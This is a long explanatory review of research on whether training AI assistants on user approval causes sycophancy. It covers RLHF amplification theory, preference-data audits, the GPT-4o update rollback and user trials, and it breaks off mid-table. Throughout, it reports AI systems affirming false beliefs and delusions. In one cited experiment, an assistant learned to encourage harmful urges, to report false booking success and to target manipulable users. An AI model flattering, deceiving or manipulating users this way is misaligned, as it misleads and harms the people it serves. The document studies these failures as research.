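# Whether training AI on user approval produces sycophancy rather than real benefit

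## How training on approval could produce sycophancy

Companies train AI assistants partly on the choices of people who read two answers to the same question and pick the one they like better. Critics argue that this teaches models to agree with users and flatter them, a behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. Some conclude that developers should train AI to serve people's wellbeing instead of their stated preferences. That remedy needs its own argument, because someone can accept that approval training makes models sycophantic and still think that a wellbeing target would be worse.

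### From ratings to behaviour

The standard way to train on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start from a language model that already writes fluent answers and then take three steps:

1. Raters compare replies. A rater sees a prompt with two or more candidate replies and marks the better one. Some raters are paid workers, others are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button.
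2. A reward model learns from the choices. This is a second neural network, which gives each reply a numerical score. Developers adjust it until the replies that raters chose tend to score above the ones they passed over. It can then score replies that no person has read.
3. The assistant trains against the reward model. It produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

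Training methods differ between assistants, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and some developers also use AI-generated judgements.

Best-of-N sampling uses the same reward model without further training of the assistant. A program generates N replies to a prompt, scores them all and shows the user only the top one. Raising N has much the same effect as training harder, because both favour replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model was trained on raters' immediate judgements, usually made before anyone could know whether the advice was good.

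### Agreement, warmth and sycophancy

Sycophancy here means agreeing with, validating or praising a user when the facts or the situation call for correction or doubt. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions, all of which must hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a view of themselves; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the reply a worse guide to the truth, for instance by leaving a false premise uncorrected. If only the first two hold, the reply may be ordinary empathy or a sensible change of mind.

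Many tests of sycophancy count how often a model changes its answer after a user objects, but an objection can contain real evidence, and then changing the answer may be rational. *BASIL* (2025) criticizes earlier tests for this reason and proposes measuring sycophancy against the standard of Bayesian updating. A model may also agree with a user's mistaken opinion because it doesn't know the right answer, which can look like flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) addresses this by counting only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt contains no opinion.

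Warmth and sycophancy are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) built *The Social Sycophancy Scale* from people's ratings of chatbot conversations, and the chatbots that people rated as more sycophantic also tended to get higher ratings for empathy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten in a warmer style. The warm models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the originals' on plain factual questions, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. This fine-tuning did not use raters' choices between replies, so a model can become more sycophantic without any new approval signal. Sycophancy in a deployed assistant therefore does not by itself prove that raters caused it.

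Experts disagree about how to define sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts, about 94% of whom thought sycophancy was a significant problem in current systems. They broadly agreed that slanting an answer towards a user's claims is sycophantic, but disagreed about whether a deferential tone, softened feedback and avoiding criticism are. The definition used can reverse a model's ranking. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark of how models respond to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark built around personal advice.

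### From a hypothesis to a chain of claims

The idea that approval training would have this effect is older than most of the evidence. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) compared the person training a powerful model to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are "Saints" who want to help, some are "Schemers" with plans of their own, and some are "Sycophants" who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. The child has no good way to tell them apart in an interview.

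Cotra argues that human evaluators are in the child's position. They sometimes approve of behaviour that only looks good, and training reinforces whatever they approve. In one of Cotra's examples, a financial model earns approval when its customers appear to make money, so it learns to put them into Ponzi schemes. Cotra was writing about future systems with something like motives. Ye and colleagues observe that most later work drops the motives and treats sycophancy as a pattern in what models produce. Sharma and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real preference data.

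The full argument, from approval training to a new target, has five links:

1. **Raters favour agreement.** They choose replies that endorse the user's view more often than the quality of those replies deserves. This fails if raters notice errors and mark them down.
2. **The reward model learns this.** It fails if the scores end up tracking accuracy, or something else, more closely than agreement.
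3. **Optimization amplifies it.** It fails if other qualities decide which replies score highest, or if the starting model hardly ever endorses errors in the first place.
4. **Users are worse off.** It fails if people discount the flattery, or if the errors do them no harm.
5. **So the target should change.** It fails if better raters or a corrected reward would fix the problem at lower cost, or if a wellbeing-based target would bring worse problems.

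Each link can fail even if the others hold. A reward model might score agreement higher even though raters don't prefer it, for example because the agreeable replies in its training data happened to be better written. Optimization might greatly amplify agreement in settings where it harms no one.

### How a small bias grows

The most precise account of how raters' choices could turn into sycophantic behaviour comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They consider a prompt in which the user signals a false belief. Let A equal 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it does not, and let r be the reward model's score. The starting model produces some mixture of endorsing and correcting replies. Training looks for the mixture with the highest average reward, minus a charge for moving away from the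 starting model. The charge is 1/β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger β makes departures cheaper, so in this paper a larger β means more optimization pressure. (Many other papers multiply the charge by β, and there the meaning is reversed.)

The best mixture has a known form. Take each reply's original probability, multiply it by exp(βr), and divide by a normalizing constant Z so that the probabilities again sum to one. Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's replies. The share of endorsing replies after training is therefore the starting model's average of A × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the original share leaves

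change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

where the covariance runs over the replies of the starting model. In words: agreement rises exactly when the replies that endorse the user's error tend to be the ones with a high exponentiated reward.

Since A takes only two values, the right-hand side also equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the starting share of endorsing replies, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(βr) among endorsing and correcting replies. If the starting model nearly always gives the right answer whatever the user believes, p is close to zero and so p(1 − p) is too. Optimization then raises the share of endorsing replies only slightly, unless the reward gap is very large.

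The condition is simpler under weak pressure, when β is small. Then exp(βr) is roughly 1 + βr, so the change in agreement is roughly β × Cov(A, r). The sign of this change then depends only on whether endorsing replies have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these two means the mean reward gap.

Strong optimization can reverse that result, because exp(βr) gives much more weight to the few best-scoring replies. Suppose every endorsing reply scores 1, while nine in ten correcting replies score 0 and the tenth scores 5. The endorsing replies have the higher mean, 1 against 0.5, so weak optimization makes the model more sycophantic. By β = 1, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh the endorsing replies, and the model becomes less sycophantic.

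The reward gap comes from the raters' choices. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two replies' scores equals the log-odds that a rater picks one over the other, ln(P/(1 − P)). Only pairs with one endorsing and one correcting reply can create a gap between the two groups. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the mean reward gap equals their average log-odds of picking the endorsing reply in these pairs. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive when that average exceeds a bound that grows with the error of fit.

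Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the average log-odds favours correction. Suppose 90% of endorsing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining 10%, which are egregious, win only 1% of the time. Raters pick the endorsing reply in about 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction. A survey showing that raters usually prefer agreement would therefore not be enough to determine which one the reward model favours.

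For best-of-N, a similar formula gives the change in agreement as N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the reply's reward quantile, the fraction of the starting model's replies that score no higher.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented to show the size of the effect. Suppose 30% of the starting model's replies endorse a user's error, and raters choosing between an endorsing reply and a correcting one pick the endorsing one 55% of the time. Assume also that all endorsing replies get the same score, and so do all correcting replies. The reward gap between the two kinds is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

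At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(0.20), or about 1.22. Endorsement rises from 30% to about 34%, which a developer might never notice. At β = 5, the multiplier is about 2.7 and endorsement rises to 54%, so the model endorses more often than not, even though the raters' mild preference has not changed. If raters pick the endorsing reply only 45% of the time, training lowers endorsement instead, to about 14% at β = 5.

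Best-of-N favors endorsing replies more strongly in this toy case. It selects the highest-scoring reply however small its lead, so an endorsing reply wins whenever at least one of the N samples is endorsing. With N = 5, that happens 83% of the time. In practice, the scores of endorsing and other replies overlap, which weakens the effect.

### The test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the predicted bias toward agreement in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and had the user either suggest a mistaken answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three reward models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the replies.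 On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the replies meant to support the user had the higher mean score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

These reward models favoured correcting mistaken users on most prompts. They favoured agreement on a third, which is still a lot but far from a general preference for flattery.

Next they split the prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N to a different model's replies. Sycophancy rose with N where the reward favoured agreement and fell with N where it favoured correction, as the theory predicts. That second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. The best-of-N result is good evidence that optimization pushes replies toward whichever behaviour the reward favours. It is weaker evidence about people, because the same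 reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning replies, and the experiment did not measure raters' log-odds.

Style may also explain part of the measured tilt. An instruction to support the user can produce a more assertive or encouraging reply, which reward models may score higher regardless of content. The paper acknowledges this problem and does not control for length or intensity of sentiment. In some prompts, the user's view can't easily be called an error. One of the printed examples asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Commercial developers also often use much larger reward models, trained on private data.

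The theorems assume a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons, and real training stops short of the optimum or exploits quirks in the scores. Either difference could change the size or direction of the effect.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. A rater may prefer a reply that feels supportive even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's mistake and reward a reply that repeats it. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own prompts. They offer this prediction as a conjecture, without proof or experiment. If it is right, thumbs-up clicks from users, a signal at issue in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update, carry more risk than ratings from strangers. The amplification does not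 depend on where the bias comes from. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to shifts in the rater's state.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a fix. They subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that endorses a false belief and otherwise train as before. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level is (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if optimization would not have raised agreement anyway. They prove that, of all the models that meet this condition, the penalized one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. In the illustration above, the penalty is 0.20, equal to the reward gap, and endorsement stays at 30%. The penalty keeps training from amplifying sycophancy but does not reduce any that the starting model already had.

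Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and some way of knowing which users are wrong. Without that knowledge, it would also punish warranted agreement. People often convey a view through framing or omission, which detectors miss, and a model trained hard against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its faults. The proposed minimal version was not tested. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports somewhat encouraging results from a related method, in which the reward comes from an explicit rubric with an entry for sycophancy. Penalizing that entry narrowed the gap between the ratings models gave identical text when the user liked it and when the user disliked it.

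A penalty could also make models less likely to accept correct information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deference to users' factual errors is partly ordinary updating on new information, with too much weight on the user's word. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic adopted a false claim more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when it said the user believed it. The models that deferred least to users also deferred least to credible sources. When half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of them from users and 27% from credible sources, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5.

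In the same experiments, the models deferred to a user's error about equally whether they were told in the prompt that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This is some evidence against the idea that the models know the right answer but defer to please the user. Approval training could still be responsible, since a habit of deference learned from raters could persist when no user is watching. The experiments also produced no consistent evidence that the mechanism behind factual deference drives inflated praise or undue validation, so flattery may have a different cause.

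## What preference data and training experiments show

Much of the later work builds on the study by Sharma and colleagues. They tested five assistants, all since superseded: Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. All five were trained with human feedback and behaved sycophantically across four tests.

The assistants praised an argument, poem or maths solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, and Llama 2 was the worst affected. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and even GPT-4 did so on 42%. The assistants also often agreed with a user who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, although they could name the right one when asked.

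To find out whether approval training had caused this, Sharma and colleagues turned to the raters' choices.

### What raters reward

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a rater would choose a reply, with the other features held equal. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices left out of its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

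Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters chose, though an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful responses, and no feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Six points is not negligible, because under the Bradley–Terry model a reply that wins 56% of the time has a reward lead of about 0.24, slightly more than the lead that strong optimization amplified in the earlier illustration. But the regression can't distinguish agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a user who is right.

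Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta made that separation in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used an AI grader to label the validity of each user's claim and to rate each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of test items. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users who compare two models' answers. Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, contains choices among four replies by annotators in five countries.

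The "gap" in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
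| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for the more agreeable reply is much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, so some of the effect that Sharma and colleagues found in the same dataset was probably approval of warranted agreement. The Chatbot Arena results are more worrying. Voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, and their overall preference for agreeable replies grew from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply on invalid moral claims, and preferred it by 7.7 points on unsupported claims that users made about themselves.

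These differences may come from who rated the replies and what they were asked to do. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF judged replies as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena voters are users picking the replies they personally like, and someone who has just described their own quarrel has a stake in the answer. Community Alignment annotators may have approached the choice as a question about values. The Arena result on moral claims fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that bias is worst when people rate answers to their own prompts. But this isn't a clean test, because HH-RLHF has the wider gap over all claims, and the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the replies.

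Personal advice is a harder case because there is often no fact to check. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the personal-advice benchmark, concludes that preference datasets reward "social sycophancy", meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as significant but small. An earlier version of *ELEPHANT*, from 2025, compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for advice from three datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing, and the actions they recommended were no less direct. This suggests that raters were rewarding a gentle manner more than bad advice.

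Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that their audit weakens the simple account in which raters generally prefer agreement and models learn to flatter from them. It does, but outside a separate experiment with AI judges they trained no model, and a small bias in the data can become a large one in the trained model. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. These percentages can't be put straight into the amplification formula, because they mix correct users with mistaken ones and don't hold the replies' other qualities equal.

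A reward model could also learn sycophancy from good judgements. If the agreeable replies in its training data were mostly better than the alternatives, it may come to score agreement itself highly, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility.

### How a reward model scores mistaken users

Sharma and colleagues had already tested the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared three replies: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 candidates and used a reward model to pick the best.

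The Claude 2 reward model scored the agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with explanations above agreement, but on the hardest of eight difficulty levels, the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, because a fuller reply might beat a bare correction simply by seeming more informative. The 45% figure has a different problem. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's probability ratings to rank difficulty, so the hardest misconceptions were those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, such as the claim that the sun looks yellow from space. A reward model with similar knowledge may have scored the agreeing reply highly because the model contained the same error. The researchers also warn that a few of their "misconceptions" may be true.

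The researchers then showed each pair of replies, one correcting a misconception with an explanation and one agreeing with it, to five crowdworkers without internet access. The workers tended to choose the correction, but did so less reliably on harder items. None of them was the user who held the misconception, so their mistakes show how hard it is to spot a persuasive falsehood but are little evidence of how much people enjoy having their own views confirmed. Better-informed raters could prevent such mistakes without changing users' preference for replies that agree with them.

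### What happens under optimization

Harder optimization against a reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, which suggests that the reward model did not favour agreement across the board. Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model, for N up to 32, to a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness. As N rose, the selected replies deferred less to users' wrong answers and repeated fewer misattributions of poems.

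Biased feedback and repeated misattributions increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. In a second, 52-billion-parameter model trained against a different reward model, biased feedback and deference to users' answers increased, while misattributions showed no clear trend.

The model repeated misattributions less often under best-of-N and more often under reinforcement learning, though both used the same reward model. This could be because best-of-N picks among replies to the test prompt itself, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model through a broad mix of other prompts, and habits learned there can carry over to the test prompt. Sharma and colleagues did not establish the cause.

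In a more informative comparison, the researchers placed a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for honesty and the assistant agreed to provide it. With that addition, the same reward model selected less sycophantic replies. In another test, they instructed a model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 replies to each misconception. On the hardest items, the reply that the ordinary Claude 2 reward model ranked first was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always ranked truthful replies first would have reduced that to about 25%, so the samples often included a truthful reply that the reward model ranked below a sycophantic one.

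This is good evidence that the reward model failed to remove sycophancy it could have removed, but weaker evidence that it created any, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that training on ratings from simulated users produced harmful behaviour in a model that had shown almost none. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and had it talk to language models that played the users and rated its replies. They then trained it on those ratings with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

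There were four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations between them:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for harmful urges such as drug use or theft. The assistant learned to encourage them.
- In a booking task, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The assistant learned to report success, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the assistant learned to leave out the risks and nudge them towards it.
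- On political questions, the assistant was fairly agreeable from the outset and came to endorse even extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background descriptions that portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it still did so when the researchers removed the explicit label. As in the theorem of Shapira and colleagues, the effect depends on the reward at each prompt. Once a prompt reveals which kind of user is writing, the other 98% approving of good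 advice does not protect the gameable 2%. This is another reason not to be too reassured by a small average gap in a preference dataset.

The obvious safeguards worked poorly. When Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, the harmful behaviour barely declined, although the models did better on safety benchmarks. Filtering out conversations that an AI judge rated harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false reports of success, but the assistant began steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues often showed no change in the harmful models.

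The main weakness of these experiments is that users rewarded harmful replies because the researchers' instructions made them do so. Williams and colleagues call their setup for advice on harmful actions unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what optimization does with exploitable feedback, but not how many real people give such feedback. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority would be enough to produce harmful behavior. Their evidence supports this, provided the model can recognize those users and the optimization is strong enough.

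### Sycophancy before preference training

People may also blame approval training for habits a model already had. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic models prompts in which a user described their background and opinions, then asked whether the model agreed with a related claim. Larger models sided with the user far more often. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and the pattern appeared even at zero steps, when a model has only learned to predict text. This suggests that raters were not its original source.

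The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found this puzzling, since a base model has no obvious reason to predict that an assistant will share the user's opinions. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests, on opinions about language research, with OpenAI's models. The base models gave the user's answer only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance (53.7% for davinci and 53.5% for its successor, davinci-002). Size made no clear difference. Two fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic, while the fine-tuned text-davinci-001 was much less so.

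In the discussion that followed, a coauthor of the original paper asked whether the two analyses had used different statistics. They had, but the results hardly changed when nostalgebraist recalculated them. Restoring a phrase that nostalgebraist had left off the end of the prompt changed the scores by only a few points. Another commenter suspected that Anthropic's "zero steps" model had already received some assistant training, although the paper indicated otherwise. The disagreement between the two analyses was never fully explained. Base models may simply differ because agreement is more common in some training text.

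In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open model families whose developers had released copies from successive stages of training. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the opinion tests from Perez and colleagues, all three base models agreed with the user 71–72% of the time. This is well above nostalgebraist's figures, although Yang and colleagues also included questions on politics and philosophy.

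The developers pre-trained each model, fine-tuned it on example conversations, and then trained it on preferences. On the ELEPHANT tests of personal advice, the base models scored 41–53% for sycophancy and the fine-tuned models 75–84%. On SycEval, however, all three fine-tuned models abandoned correct answers under pressure less often than their base models. Preference training then raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons (three models on three benchmarks), by an average of 4.2 points. Three of those increases were in OLMo 3. Its largest increase on the opinion tests, 11.7 points, came after preference training, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

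Yang and colleagues also measured a pattern of activity in the models that is associated with agreeing with the user. In all three model families, preferred replies activated this pattern more than rejected ones, so the preference data did lean towards agreement. But fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the datasets that activated the pattern most were all fine-tuning datasets.

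This is the strongest evidence against treating preference training as the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. It applies less readily to commercial assistants. The three developers trained directly on pairs of replies, without a separate reward model to optimize against, so the comparison provides little evidence about the heavy optimization that Shapira and colleagues analyse. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from frontier models that had themselves undergone preference training, so some of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning could have been copied from another company's assistant, which had learned it through approval training. They could not check this because the frontier developers keep their training recipes secret.

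Some sycophancy can be brought out without training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points.

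## What deployed systems and user trials show

Real people, too, may approve of replies that do them no good. In April 2025, OpenAI found this out by accident.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version did well in offline tests and in an A/B test, where the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, which no launch test measured. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company weighed the testers' unease against the users' response and decided to launch the update because users liked it.

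The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. This fits the theory of amplification. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thought each change may have contributed, though each had looked beneficial by itself. It did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data. Staff had also been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the new reward may have worsened an existing problem.

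User approval also influenced the decision to launch. A company could keep thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of training and still end up with a sycophantic model if it applied best-of-N selection to whole models, building several candidates and releasing the one that test users like best.

User feedback, one of the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend, also helped to expose the problem. It had not shown up in quick ratings from a small test group, but it became plain within two days of general use. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be a better signal, but it still measures what users like.

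Developers may also choose flattery deliberately. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that sycophancy was trained in with RLHF after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. If this secondhand account from one person is accurate, developers made the model sycophantic in response to users' displeasure, and reward model drift isn't needed to explain it.

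### What Claude users rated highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Claude models classified each conversation by its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a validation set, more than 95% of the classifications fell within one severity level of a human's rating.

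About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. The rates were about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk was concentrated in certain topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

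Sycophantic validation was the most common route to distorted beliefs in the moderate and severe cases, and outright fabrication was rare. Some users described elaborate plots against them or said they were prophets, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Most of these users asked for validation and built on it when they got it.

Sharma and colleagues examined user approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than the sample average. This held for distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions, and was consistent across topics.

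When conversations in the rated sample contained signs that harm had actually occurred, the thumbs-up rate was well below average for distorted actions and value judgements, but above average for false beliefs. Most users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships. Other users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. In the December sample, signs of actual harm appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

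Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified harm. Their markers for actions and value judgements often included regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. Their markers for beliefs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is close to praise. Still, the contrast matters for attempts to fix approval training by asking for ratings later, which could catch a message the user regrets, but someone who still believes in the plot would probably rate the conversation well again.

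Only a self-selected minority of users give ratings, and Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. "Potential for distortion" is also broader than sycophancy. A user who asks for a ready-made message to an ex-partner may be pleased simply because Claude wrote it. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, yet the share of rated conversations with potential for distortion rose over the year. The rise is hard to interpret because the people giving feedback may have changed, but sycophancy alone is unlikely to explain it.

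Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favours disempowering replies, such as a flat verdict on a question of values that the user should settle. They generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies picked the best. Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much.

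The reward model therefore did not show the strong preference for such replies that the raw thumbs data would suggest. It did not reliably discourage them either, and sometimes picked one over a better alternative. The prompts were artificial and the AI grader was noisy, so a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Still, the link between users' approval and learned reward looks weak for this reward model.

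### Advice about personal conflicts

Ratings of past conversations can't show how agreement affects people, because people who seek validation differ from those who don't. Randomized trials avoid this problem. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions, then ran three such trials (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026).

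The paper's headline figure is that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Press accounts differ on whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* calls a chatbot "49 percent more likely" to affirm the user, while The Decoder uses similar wording in its text but percentage points in a caption.

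The 49 is a difference in percentage points. On general advice questions, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The paper's chart shows each model's difference from that 39%, ranging from 38 to 55 points. A relative increase of 48% would have put the models' average at only 58%. The 49 matches the average of the results on three datasets: 48 on general advice, 51 on Reddit posts about personal conflicts and 47 on statements describing harmful acts.

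The human endorsement rate on the Reddit posts was 0% because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the community had found the poster in the wrong. Models' rates on these posts ranged from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for Alibaba's Qwen. On general advice, the rate counts only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly declined to endorse the action, which left a typical model with 885 replies to 3,027 questions. The preprint, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) under the same title, reports the same pattern when the other replies are included. It also notes that the GPT-4o version tested dates from November 2024, so that model was already endorsing users too readily months before OpenAI's April update.

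The three trials had 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves as someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past for eight rounds with a chatbot that researchers had instructed either to approve or to disapprove of their conduct. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how the group that received approval differed from the group that received criticism.

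| Trial | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
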